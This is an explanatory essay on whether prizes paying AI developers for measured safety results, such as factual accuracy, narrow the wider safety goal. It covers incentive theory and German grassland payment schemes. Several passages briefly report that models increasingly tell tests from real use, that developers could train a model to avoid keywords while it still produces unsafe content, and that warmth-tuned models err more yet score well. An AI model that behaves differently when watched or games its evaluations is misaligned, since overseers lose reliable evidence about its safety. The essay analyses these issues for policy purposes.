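# Paying for measured AI safety: do rewards tied to a few indicators narrow the wider goal?

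## What it means to pay for measured AI safety

Paying for measured AI safety means promising money to AI developers if their systems reach a stated result on a safety test. Some economists and policy groups favour such payments because, in their view, developers earn more from a more capable model but pay little for the harm an unsafe one does to other people. In one version, a public body picks a test of factual accuracy, sets a pass mark, and promises a fixed sum to the first developer whose model reaches it. Rehse and Valet (2024) propose a scheme of this kind for the European Union, with factual correctness as their example, in *Safe AI Made in the EU*, a policy brief written with Johannes Walter for the German research institute ZEW.

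A developer that competes for the prize also does safety work that the prize doesn't pay for. Its staff check whether the model would help someone build a weapon, guard the model against theft, study how long conversations affect lonely users, and write up what they find. Once the developer can earn money for accuracy, this other work might shrink if engineers move to the paid task. It might also continue as before if the developer hires new people for the prize, or improve if better fact-checking tools turn out to be useful elsewhere.

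The *indicator* is the quantity the payer measures and bases the reward on, in this example the share of test questions the model answers correctly. The *wider goal* is everything the payer wants from the policy, whether or not anyone measures it. *Narrowing* is a fall in the unrewarded parts of the wider goal compared with what would have happened without the reward. *Positive spillover* is an improvement in those parts that comes from work on the rewarded part.

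A *result-based payment* rewards a measured outcome, whereas other payments reward a prescribed action, such as running a particular test or hiring a safety team. *Using outcomes-based contracting to tackle the climate crisis* (Blavatnik School of Government, 2022) reviews 71 environmental contracts that pay by result and warns that rewarding only one outcome can have unintended effects on an ecosystem. *Pull funding* is money that a payer promises in advance and hands over only when someone delivers the stated result, while a research grant pays for the attempt. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) discusses other ways that money can influence developers, including insurance, auditing, procurement rules and investors' checks, but does not present any of them as a payment for a measured result.

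### What the wider goal contains, and which parts have a usable measure

A government that wants safe AI usually has several goals. It wants to stop models from helping criminals and hostile states (misuse), keep people in charge of systems that act on their own (loss of control), and stop outsiders from stealing or hijacking a model (security). It also wants models not to mislead or harm users, and developers to report honestly what their own tests found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review that drew on more than 100 experts, adds to this list effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

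Tests cover these parts very unevenly, with misuse covered comparatively well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three methods: automated question sets, red-teaming (in which specialists try to draw dangerous help out of the model), and trials that compare people who have the model with people who do not. Anyone can repeat the question sets, but they capture little of the back-and-forth of a real attempt at misuse. The trials come closer to measuring what a government wants to know.

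Until recently, the public record contained almost nothing on loss of control. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks (standard test sets) by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to assess. Of the questions relevant to the code, an average of 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned a model's ability to evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research alone. The six are general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and social bias, so the count excludes the dangerous-capability tests that developers run themselves.

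Public tests have multiplied since. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) maps 40 core benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through software tools. Most risk categories now have at least one benchmark, but the paper found none for failures that spread from agent to agent. Better coverage has not yet produced firm conclusions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence as mixed for some of the properties that matter most to the risk of losing control of AI.

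Benchmarks cover part of security, and the same mapping counts seven for attacks on an agent's stored memory. But questioning a model can't show whether a thief could copy it from the developer's servers, because that depends on staff, buildings and networks. Effects on users are even harder to measure. In a study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts.

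There is hardly any measure of honest reporting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, while results on responsible-AI benchmarks remain sparse. Counting published results cannot show what companies held back.

Even a test that exists may track harm badly. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% test only for risks that the designers had listed beforehand and that 79% reduce safety to a rate of passes and failures. One of their proposed corrections multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests in practice:

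calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm requests made up about 0.05% of queries and sexual requests about 5.9%. The formula gives roughly one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 queries and one unrefused sexual request in 110. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, 1.2 × 10⁻³, which does not follow from its formula and inputs. A payer that rewarded the refusal rate would see a 13-point gap between the two categories, although their estimated exposure differs by a factor of about 800.

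The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general failure of pre-release test results to reliably predict what happens after release. One reason for the gap is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The report's evidence stops in December 2025, but *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece published on the OECD's AI policy site after June 2026, still treats the gap as open.

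A payer has to choose an indicator it can score, and factual accuracy is far easier to score than candour or resistance to oversight. The parts of the wider goal that a payment leaves out are therefore likely to be the hardest to check later.

### Five outcomes that critics run together

The complaint that people "only do what you pay them for" mixes up at least five outcomes, with different causes and different traces.

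*Effort diversion* is narrowing that occurs because paid and unpaid work compete for the same time, money or staff. For example, a developer might move ten engineers from weapons-related testing to fact-checking because only fact-checking can win a prize. This diversion should be visible in staff hours and budgets. It may not occur if the developer can afford to hire ten more engineers.

*Stopping at the threshold* means making no further improvement once the indicator reaches the paid level. If the prize requires 95% accuracy, a developer whose model scores 95.1% stops working on accuracy even though it could have reached 98%. The loss is in accuracy itself, and nothing outside the paid task need suffer. When many recipients do this, their results cluster just above the threshold.

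*Motivation crowding* is a change, usually a loss, in people's unpaid reasons to pursue a goal, caused by paying them. For example, researchers who used to report any flaw they found might start asking whether a flaw counts towards the prize. The change is hard to see while people are being paid, because the payment itself sustains the behaviour. Their behaviour after the payment ends is better evidence of it.

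*Gaming* raises an indicator without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Rehse and Valet imagine a payer that scores safety by whether a model avoids certain keywords, so developers train the model to avoid them, but it still produces unsafe content in other words. A second, independent test of the same quality can expose this. Staff records may not, because the developer can game the indicator without moving anyone off other work.

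*Narrowing by the payer* happens when the government comes to treat the indicator as the goal, and it can happen even if every developer behaves impeccably. For example, a minister might report a single accuracy figure to parliament as the state of AI safety, and the next budget might then drop funding for loss-of-control testing.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Raising the pass level from 95% to 99% deals with developers who would have stopped at 95%, but it also makes the prize harder to win, and so may pull more engineers away from work the prize doesn't reward. Keeping test questions secret makes gaming harder, but it doesn't help with researchers whose reasons for doing the work have changed.

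Two laws often come up in discussions of incentives. Goodhart's law, in its usual wording, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary economics in 1975, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern made popular. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is broader. It holds that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more its use distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

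A measure can stop being informative without the goal getting worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two, and ask what happens to G as one selects for ever higher M. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the correlation between M and G fades to zero among the selected cases, but the expected value of G keeps rising. They call this case "benign". In another example, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, which makes extreme errors fairly common, and the expected value of G falls towards its minimum. The model doesn't include staff with limited hours, so it has no direct bearing on effort diversion. But it does show that one can't infer damage to the wider goal merely because an indicator has stopped being informative.

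### Why a fall in unpaid work proves nothing on its own

Suppose a developer that entered the accuracy competition spent 100,000 staff hours on unpaid safety work in the year before the offer and 80,000 in the year after. It is tempting to blame the prize. But suppose also that a similar developer, which could not enter, went from 100,000 hours to 70,000 over the same period, perhaps because investors were pressing the whole industry to release models faster. The change to put down to the prize is then

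(80,000 − 100,000) − (70,000 − 100,000) = +10,000 hours

and the reward, if anything, protected the unpaid work. The opposite error is just as easy. Unpaid work that rises from 100,000 hours to 110,000 has still narrowed if it would have reached 130,000 without the reward.

The subtraction works only if the two developers would have changed by the same amount without the prize. Researchers can make that assumption much safer by choosing at random who receives the offer, provided the groups are large enough. If they can't do that, records from several earlier years help, because they can show that a decline of 20,000 hours a year began long before the prize and so could have happened without it. The comparison will be hard to make in AI because a handful of companies build the leading models, a public prize would probably be open to most of them, and a company that stays out may still copy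 what its rivals do to win.

Detecting narrowing also requires measuring the unpaid work. A study that finds no narrowing covers only the unpaid work that somebody recorded, which may be the least worrying part. Many evaluations concentrate on the paid target. The outcomes that the Blavatnik School of Government summarises are mainly of this sort: energy-saving contracts largely achieved their savings, water partnerships in India made little or no progress towards their targets, and a cocoa project in Peru reached two of its four targets. These results are evidence about whether paying for results achieves the paid targets, but hardly any evidence about narrowing.

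To use a payment scheme as evidence on whether rewards narrow the wider goal, we therefore need to know what the payer rewarded, what it left out, and what happened to the part it left out. We also need to know whether the evidence comes from a lottery, a comparison group, an earlier trend, or only the impressions of people who were there.

Most of the available answers come from outside AI, because almost no one has yet paid an AI developer for a measured safety result. Public bodies and charities have paid farmers for the plants in their grassland, landholders for trees, doctors for meeting treatment targets and teachers for test scores, and companies have tied managers' bonuses to accident records. Some of these schemes ran long enough for researchers to also track the work that wasn't rewarded. They resemble paying for measured AI safety in that the payer sees a number and the recipient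 controls a good deal of work that the number does not reflect. But a medical practice is very different from a company whose product changes every few months, so numbers from one will not transfer to the other.

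## Why a measured reward can draw effort away from unmeasured work

Whether an accuracy prize pulls engineers off weapons testing depends on how the two kinds of work compete inside the company. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the basic theory, using a dispute over teachers' pay as one of its main examples. Around 1990, supporters of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills that the tests covered, and argued that a fixed wage would be better. In the paper's model, the opponents can be right even if teachers respond strongly to money and the tests are accurate.

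The model has a principal, who pays, and an agent, who has several things to do at once. For AI safety, the principal would be the public body that offers the prize and the agent would be the developer. (Researchers have also applied the multitask model to AI systems themselves, but here the agent is a company or a person.)

### Two tasks and one payment

Suppose a developer puts effort a1 into factual accuracy and effort a2 into weapons testing. The prize pays w for each unit of a1 and nothing for a2. The developer also gains m from each unit of either, for reasons of its own: fewer lawsuits, a better name with customers, staff who care about the work. Its effort costs

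½(a1² + a2²) + k·a1·a2

Because of the squared terms, each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. The final term links the two tasks. If k is positive, work on accuracy makes weapons testing more expensive, for example because both need the same ten engineers. If k is zero, neither task affects the cost of the other, perhaps because the developer can easily hire ten more. If k is negative, each task makes the other cheaper, for example because both use the same testing software. Holmstrom and Milgrom use more general cost functions, but this one is simple enough to solve by hand if k is between −1 and 1.

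The developer chooses a1 and a2 to make the following as large as possible:

(m + w)·a1 + m·a2 − ½(a1² + a2²) − k·a1·a2

It adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives two equations:

m + w = a1 + k·a2

m = a2 + k·a1

The second equation gives a2 = m − k·a1. Putting that into the first and solving for a1, then working back to a2, gives

a1 = (m + w − k·m) / (1 − k²)

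a2 = (m − k·(m + w)) / (1 − k²)

In the formula for unpaid effort, the reward w appears only multiplied by −k. The sign of k therefore decides whether a higher reward lowers unpaid effort, leaves it alone or raises it. With m = 1 and a reward that rises from 0 to 0.5, the numbers are:

| k | Paid effort (a1) | Unpaid effort (a2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 → 1.5 | 1 → 1 |
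| −0.5 | 2 → 2.67 | 2 → 2.33 |

The top row shows effort diversion and the bottom row shows positive spillover. The payer offered the same reward in both. The bottom row starts higher because a negative k makes all the work easier, so only the changes within a row matter.

A reward can divert effort and still raise the total value of the work. At k = 0.5, if the payer cares equally about the two tasks, the total rises from 1.33 to 1.67. If weapons testing counts three times as much as accuracy, the total falls from 2.67 to 2.33. Because a2 = m − k·a1, each extra unit of paid effort reduces unpaid effort by k units. The payer therefore gains only if unpaid effort is worth less than 1/k times as much per unit as paid effort, or less than twice as much at k = 0.5. These calculations leave out the cost of the reward.

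Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the reward that gives payer and agent together the largest gain, after subtracting the costs of effort and of risk. If the payer values the two tasks at B1 and B2 per unit, their formula becomes, in the notation used here,

w* = (B1 − k·B2) / (1 + r·σ²·(1 − k²))

where r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of random error in the indicator. With no random error, k = 0.5 and equal values of 1, the best reward is 0.5, exactly the one in the table. If B2 is 3, the formula gives −0.5. The payer would do best to discourage work on accuracy, and if it can't do that it should pay nothing.

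Diversion is most severe when k reaches 1, meaning that an hour spent on one task is an hour lost to the other. The formulas above divide by zero at that point, and any reward, however small, moves all the effort to the paid task. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a builder who remodels a house. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time but has no measure of courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without those things, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

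A reward can draw effort away only because the builder does some good work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy their work up to a point and will, within that limit, divide their time as the payer asks. The same assumption appears above as m. An agent with no reasons of its own to do the work, and a k of zero or more, would do no unpaid work, so a reward would have nothing to draw away. AI developers do a good deal of safety work that no public body pays for, so a reward could draw effort away from it.

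### When the payment changes people's own reasons

Holmstrom and Milgrom treat these unpaid reasons as fixed. To allow for motivation crowding, give each task its own value, m1 for the paid one and m2 for the unpaid one, and let the payment change both:

a2 = (m2 − k·(m1 + w)) / (1 − k²)

Unpaid effort can now fall even at k = 0, where the formula reduces to a2 = m2. Suppose the developer's staff take the prize as a sign that the government really cares about accuracy, and m2 drops from 1 to 0.8. Weapons testing also drops from 1 to 0.8, although the developer has moved no engineers and had no shortage of them. At k = 0.5, the same drop adds to the effect of diversion, and unpaid effort ends at 0.07 instead of 0.33. At k = −0.5, a fall of 0.25 in m2 exactly cancels the spillover.

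Crowding can also reduce effort on the paid task. At k = 0, that effort is m1 + w, so if a reward of 0.1 lowers m1 by 0.3, effort falls by 0.2. This is most likely with small rewards, if people's reasons change mainly because there is a payment and less because of its size.

Engel's (2015) review of how to design payments for environmental services, *The Devil in the Detail*, reports evidence from behavioural economics that very low payments can backfire in this way. Engel adds that one scheme worked even though it paid landholders less than the income they gave up, probably because they wanted to conserve the land anyway. In her reading, low payments risk weakening such motives over time, so that people do less after the money stops than they did before it started.

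Behaviour after a payment ends is good evidence of crowding. In the formula, when w goes back to zero, unpaid effort returns to its old level if m has not changed, but stays below it if m has fallen for good. A forest scheme in Uganda provides this kind of evidence.

The change in m can also be positive. Engel cites experiments by Narloch and colleagues, who found that where people mostly look after their own interests, payments for a group's results were more likely to crowd out conservation motives, while payments for individual results seemed to strengthen them. So the theory needs a term for crowding, but the sign of that term can't be known in advance.

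### What a pass mark does

The reward discussed so far rises a little with each extra unit of effort, whereas a prize with a pass mark pays one lump sum for reaching the mark. In farm policy, the OECD similarly contrasts a payment for keeping a farm's nitrogen balance below 50 kg per hectare with a payment for each kilogram of reduction.

Take k = 0 and a prize of 0.5 for any developer whose a1 reaches 2. Without the prize, a developer sets a1 equal to m, its own gain from the work. Moving up from there to 2 leaves it worse off, before it collects the prize, by

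½·(2 − m)²

A developer with m = 0.6 would lose 0.98 to win 0.5, so it ignores the prize. One with m = 1.5 would lose only 0.125, so it raises its effort to 2. It stops there because, for its own reasons, it values each further unit at only 1.5, and that unit would cost more than 2. A developer with m = 2.2 was already above the mark, so it collects the 0.5 without changing its effort.

The payer therefore buys improvement only from developers somewhat below the threshold. Moving the threshold doesn't by itself solve this. The payer would pay more developers for no change if it were lower, and some developers who would have tried to reach it would stop trying if it were higher. Payments for species-rich grassland in Germany have thresholds like this.

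Engel thinks that paying for what would have happened anyway may well be the most serious design problem in existing environmental payments. A payer could instead reward only improvement over a baseline, but it would then have to estimate what each recipient would have done without the money. It would also pay nothing to those who behaved well before the payments began, which may weaken their reasons to continue. Engel describes a farming programme in Colombia, Costa Rica and Nicaragua that tried to avoid this by making continuing payments only for practices new to the farm and an initial payment to farmers who had acted early.

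One advantage of a pass mark is that it can limit how much effort developers divert from unpaid work. The equation a2 = m − k·a1 holds however the payer structures the reward, so when k is positive, the loss of unpaid effort depends on how much paid effort rises. A developer that stops at the mark diverts no further effort, and one that ignores the prize or had already passed diverts none.

If luck affects the score, a developer just short of the mark can win a prize with a lucky result and loses nothing from an unlucky one. It therefore has a reason to enter a version of its model whose scores vary more from test to test. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies an agent who can add such noise at no cost. If the agent doesn't mind risk and can't be made to pay money back, the best contract pays in proportion to output, with no jumps.

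However, this result depends on the setting. *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers* (Palomino and Prat, 2002) also lets the agent choose how much risk to take, and finds that under general conditions the best contract pays a fixed sum for a return above a threshold. Neither paper focuses on an unmeasured second task, so they help with the shape of the reward but not with whether it narrows the wider goal.

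### How far an indicator points away from the goal

Real indicators rarely reward only one task. A test of misuse, for example, might also pick up some security flaws. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. Risk is the part of the score that the agent doesn't control.

Distortion is the angle between two lists of weights: how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the payer's goal, and how much it adds to the indicator. The cosine of the angle is 1 if both lists weight the tasks in the same proportions, and 0 if effort aimed at raising the indicator adds nothing to the goal.

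Suppose weapons testing matters three times as much as accuracy, so the goal has weights (1, 3). An indicator that counts only accuracy has weights (1, 0), and

cosine = (1·1 + 3·0) / (√(1² + 3²) · √(1² + 0²)) = 1/√10 = 0.32

An indicator that counts both tasks equally, with weights (1, 1), gives 4/(√10·√2) = 0.89. Its weights are still wrong, but it points in roughly the right direction.

If k is zero and there is no random error, the most a payer can gain from an indicator, after the cost of effort, is the gain from a perfect indicator times the square of the cosine. The accuracy-only indicator therefore captures 10% of the perfect indicator's gain and the equal-weight indicator captures 80%, a larger difference than the two cosines suggest. The best rate of pay also doubles, from 1 to 2 per point, because the payer has less reason to fear strong rewards when the indicator covers more of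 what the payer wants.

Accuracy and security can be highly correlated across companies even when the angle between them is large. Developers with large safety teams may do well on both, yet an extra hour spent on accuracy may do nothing for security. A reward for accuracy pays for those extra hours. A payer who uses accuracy as a stand-in for security because the two are correlated may therefore get no improvement in security.

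The cosine also leaves out k. In the table above, paying for the indicator (1, 0) raised unpaid effort when k was −0.5 and cut it when k was 0.5. So the payer needs to know both how much of the goal the indicator covers and what happens to effort on the rest when people work harder on the covered part.

Zabel and Roe (2009), in *Performance Payments for Environmental Services*, apply the economic theory of incentives to conservation, where some schemes pay landholders for environmental results. They focus on Baker's two problems. A farmer may do everything right and still lose the payment because of bad weather, and the measured result may be a distorted measure of what the payer wants.

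Zabel and Roe suggest paying for relative performance when risks are shared. In Engel's description, a farmer's payment could depend on how the nitrate in the soil compares with the average for farms in the area. A wet year affects all the farms, so it doesn't change the comparison. This deals only with risk, and a farmer who does better than the neighbours on nitrate still earns nothing for birds or hedgerows.

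Swedish policy on predators shows how a less distorted indicator can help. Until 1996 the state compensated reindeer herders for animals killed by lynx and wolverines. Herders had to find the carcass to claim, so the policy rewarded searching for dead reindeer, which does nothing for predators. *Performance Payments for Groups* (Zabel, Bostedt and Engel, 2013) describes how Sweden then began to pay herding villages 200,000 kronor (about $30,000) for each lynx or wolverine offspring certified on their land. The sum slightly exceeds the damage an animal is expected to do over its lifetime. Every further birth earns the village more, so the village has no reason to stop at a set target. Herders can also choose their own methods.

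The new indicator is close to the goal of having more lynx and wolverines. Because it counts only those two species, it would be a poor indicator for a payer who wanted the whole mountain ecosystem to thrive. Zabel and colleagues note that finding an undistorted indicator can be difficult, and that paying for inputs may also cause distortion.

### Remedies and what each one costs

The simplest remedy is to pay less. At k = 0.5, cutting the reward from 0.5 to 0.25 raises unpaid effort from 0.33 to 0.5 but lowers paid effort from 1.33 to 1. The smaller reward causes half the loss in unpaid effort and half the gain in paid effort, so each unit of paid effort gained still reduces unpaid effort by half a unit.

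A weaker reward also exposes recipients to less risk. In laboratory experiments reported in *Should Conservation Contracts Include Incentive Payments*, total effort peaked when only part of the payment depended on results, and fewer people took part when all of it did. These findings support tying only part of a payment to results, but they provide little evidence about whether rewards draw effort away from unmeasured work.

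In some settings, a distorted indicator also justifies a stronger reward. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, add two forces that work over time: people's concern for their careers, and the "ratchet effect", in which good results today lead the payer to demand more tomorrow. With these in the model, more distortion may raise the best level of pay. The case for paying less when an indicator is distorted therefore applies to one-off rewards, but not always to repeated ones.

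A payer that keeps rewards low can use rules instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by making competing activities less attractive, and that employers rely on restrictions where performance is hard to measure. In their example, an office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls more easily than it can limit them to 2% of working hours. A government could likewise require a set amount of weapons testing from any developer entering the accuracy competition. It could check that the developer ran the tests, but checking how well it ran them would be much harder.

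Another remedy is a broader indicator. If the payer in the example rewards both tasks at 0.5, effort on each rises from 0.67 to 1, even at k = 0.5. This is the most direct remedy for diversion, but it applies only to work that someone can measure. Adding a poor measure of, say, resistance to oversight brings random error into the score, for which recipients will want compensation, and gives them something new to game. The payer also has to choose the weights. Sometimes one cheap measure covers several goals. The OECD notes that a farm's nitrogen surplus reflects several environmental effects, including those on water quality. It is unclear whether AI safety has an equivalent.

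Holmstrom and Milgrom favour designing jobs to avoid this problem. In their model, a payer with two identical workers does best to give one all the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and the other all the hard-to-measure tasks, with weak rewards. The first worker then has no unmeasured work to neglect. A developer could have one team compete for the prize and another do weapons testing, or a government could leave weapons testing to a public institute and offer prizes only for accuracy.

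Separating the tasks fails if managers can still move money and people between the teams, since the tasks then compete for those resources. Some tasks also can't be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that a worker who produces the output usually also determines its quality, and that their model exaggerates how freely the payer can sort tasks. And separation is a mistake if k is negative. At k = −0.5, the developer that did both kinds of work put 2.33 into the unpaid work. If splitting the teams cuts the link between the tasks and brings k to zero, that figure falls to 1.

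A payer can also drop the formula and let a panel judge the developer's safety work as a whole. The panel can consider things nobody knows how to score, and can withhold money from a developer that has plainly neglected everything outside the test. But the developer can no longer predict what its effort will earn. It may suspect the panel of favouring rivals, or the government of looking for an excuse not to pay. It also has a reason to spend time impressing the panel. Holmstrom and Milgrom say bureaucratic rules exist partly to restrain such "influence activities".

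Finally, the payer can announce the reward but not which indicator it will use. Suppose it will reward either accuracy or weapons testing at 0.5, and will choose by coin toss after the work is done. Each task then has an expected reward of 0.25. At k = 0.5, a developer that doesn't mind risk raises both efforts from 0.67 to 0.83. A developer that dislikes risk has a further reason to balance the two, because equal effort earns the same reward whichever task is chosen.

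Unlike secret test questions, the coin toss leaves developers unsure which quality the payer will score. That uncertainty is awkward for pull funding, which relies on a clear promise, and developers will want a larger prize to make up for it. The payer must also be able to measure every task that might come up, and developers know that the coin toss can't select work that has no measure.

### What only evidence can settle

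All of these remedies depend on two quantities that the theory leaves blank: k, and the change in m. Writing Δ for a change brought about by the reward, the change in unpaid effort is

Δa2 = (Δm2 − k·(Δm1 + w)) / (1 − k²)

A study of a payment scheme usually observes only the left-hand side, the change in unpaid effort. Suppose it finds that a reward of 0.5 cut unpaid effort by 0.33. That result fits k = 0.5 with unchanged motives, but it fits k = 0 with a fall of 0.33 in m2 equally well. Giving the unpaid work to a separate team would solve the problem in the first case but might do nothing in the second, because that team's staff may also have decided that their work no longer counts. Only staff records or behaviour after the payment ends would help to tell the two cases apart.

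A finding of no change is ambiguous too, since a spillover can hide a loss of motivation of the same size.

k can also change over time. In the month after a government announces a prize, a developer's engineering staff is largely fixed, so paid and unpaid work compete for the same people. A year later, the developer may have hired more engineers or built tools that help with both kinds of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider their model best suited to pay over short periods, from a month to perhaps a year, so it gives little guidance on how long diversion lasts. Even a rich developer can have a high k if the specialists it needs are scarce.

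## Grassland payments in Germany: indicator species and payment thresholds

Several German states pay farmers for meadows in which a set number of listed wildflower species grow. The farmer decides when to mow and how much fertiliser to spread. The number of listed species is an indicator for the wider goal, which is the variety of life in the grassland, including birds, insects and plants that are not on the list.

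### How Baden-Württemberg paid for flowers

MEKA-B4, the first such scheme to receive money from the EU's Common Agricultural Policy, began in Baden-Württemberg in 2000. *Result-Based Agri-Environment Measures* (Russi, Margue and Keenleyside, 2014) describes how it worked and reports interviews with 24 farmers. Before 2000, the state paid farmers to mow on fixed dates and only once or twice a year, compared with three to five times on intensive farms. The agriculture ministry found this less effective than it had hoped, because grass grows at different speeds in different places and years, and making hay takes several days of dry weather.

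For the new scheme, two grassland specialists drew up a list of 28 wildflower species and groups of species. They chose plants that are easy to recognise and tend to grow in species-rich meadows. To test a meadow, the farmer walks its longest diagonal and divides the route into thirds. Each third must contain at least four plants from the list within reach of the farmer's outstretched arms, so a single flowery corner is not enough to qualify. The four plants can differ from one third to the next.

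The state paid €50 a year for each qualifying hectare until 2009, and €60 after that. It based the later figure on the profit a farmer gives up by mowing twice a year instead of three times. The ministry estimated that a hectare mown three times brought in €770 and cost €384 to work, while a hectare mown twice brought in €611 and cost €286. The lost profit is

(770 − 384) − (611 − 286) = €61

A meadow with twelve listed plants in each third earned exactly as much as one with four.

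Farmers declared their own results. Officials checked about 5% of the farms in the wider MEKA programme each year. They chose a fifth of these at random and the rest because those farms seemed likely to break the rules. Anyone who made a false claim had to repay everything received for the flowers since signing the five-year contract. Officials checked about 4,200 parcels between 2008 and 2010 and found violations on only 0.9% to 1.4% of them.

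So the payments mostly went to meadows that had the required flowers. The effect on other wildlife is much less clear. Officials, experts and farmers' organisations told Russi and colleagues they believed the scheme helped conserve species-rich grassland, but at the time of the interviews nobody had monitored its effect on biodiversity.

### What farmers said about the money

In spring 2013, Russi and colleagues interviewed 17 farmers who took part in the scheme and seven who did not. The local offices that checked the farms supplied the names, and all the farmers came from two districts, so the sample may not represent the rest of the state.

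Eleven of the 17 participants had changed nothing when they joined, because they already farmed in a way that kept the flowers. Of the other six, two began to mow later, three used less fertiliser and one switched to another type of fertiliser. Russi and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Matzdorf and Lorenz in which a larger share, 48% of 90 participants, had changed how they farmed.

The scheme's main purpose was to keep farmers from intensifying, so it matters more what they would have done without it. Russi and colleagues asked the participants what they would do if the state suspended the payment. Eleven expected to carry on as before, four said they would farm more intensively, and two weren't sure. These answers are predictions, and the farmers might act differently if the payment stopped.

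Even so, they allow a rough estimate of what the state paid for each hectare it protected. If all 17 farmers had enrolled the same area and only four would have intensified, the state paid

€60 × 17/4 = €255

for every hectare whose management depended on the payment. If the two undecided farmers would also have intensified, the figure falls to €170. Russi and colleagues think the answers may understate the scheme's effect. A farmer who expects no major change might still use slightly more fertiliser or mow a few days earlier, and many small changes of this kind could do a lot of damage to the flowers.

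The payment seems to have mattered most on difficult land. Three participants had meadows too steep, narrow or infertile for intensive farming. All three had changed their methods when they joined, and two said they would change again without the money. The third would carry on only because he had already spent about €250,000 on hay-drying machinery. If farmers abandon meadows like these, scrub and then woodland replace the flowers.

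A payment of €60 was far too little for most dairy farmers. One who had not joined the scheme asked, "What would we do with all the hay?" Dairy cows need protein-rich grass, which farmers cut early, before the wildflowers have set seed.

The interviews contain little sign of motivation crowding. Eleven participants rated the statement that environmental protection should be a priority for farm policy 4.5 or 5 out of 5, while no non-participant rated it above 4. This difference probably existed before the payments, since Matzdorf and Lorenz also found that participants already cared about conservation when they joined. But 13 of the 17 said they had learned something about wildflowers or how to manage them through the scheme, and six of those said they had become more aware of how their work affected the flowers. The payment may have strengthened some farmers' own reasons to look after their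 meadows, but it's hard to be sure because all of them were still receiving it.

### A rival payment for biogas

The clearest sign of diversion in Baden-Württemberg involves a separate subsidy for biogas. German law guarantees producers a fixed price for 20 years, and farmers can make biogas from grass. But they have to cut the grass early, which prevents the wildflowers from seeding. A meadow's first cut can therefore earn money from biogas or help the meadow qualify for the flower payment, but not both. The second cut is less of a problem because the flowers have seeded by then.

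The number of biogas plants in the state rose from 283 in 2004 to 858 in 2013. The area under MEKA-B4 fell from 66,112 hectares in 2003 to 42,860 in 2012, or from about 12% of the state's grassland to 8%. Russi and colleagues interviewed farmers, officials and other experts. Most of the farmers and almost all of the officials and other experts said biogas was drawing farmers away from the scheme.

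Biogas was one of several causes. Some farmers discovered during their first contract that they had overestimated how many species their meadows contained, and did not renew. Others could switch to a different conservation payment. Rising prices for farm products also made intensive farming more attractive. The steepest fall came between 2003 and 2007, when many of the first contracts ended. Nobody has separated these causes, so the share due to biogas is unknown.

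The government's biogas subsidy was meant to help the climate, but it probably caused the loss of some of the state's flower-rich meadows. A study that counted only the energy produced would have missed this.

### From one threshold to several

If a scheme's only payment threshold is four indicator species, farmers have no financial reason to encourage a fifth. Schaub, Pfaff and Bonev (2025), in *Biodiversity and the design of result-based payments*, tested whether additional thresholds would help. They compared a pilot in Lower Saxony, a state in northern Germany, with the existing scheme. The pilot kept that scheme's single threshold and added higher ones.

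Schaub and colleagues measured bird diversity, although the payment thresholds were based only on plants. They used more than 6.7 million records of birds seen by members of the public over 16 years. To isolate the pilot's effect, they used staggered difference-in-differences. This method adapts the subtraction shown earlier for two developers' staff hours to thresholds introduced at different times.

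Bird diversity rose under the pilot compared with the single-threshold scheme. This is evidence that paying for plants also helped birds. It also counts against the fear that a stronger reward for the listed plants would lead farmers to neglect other wildlife, at least for birds.

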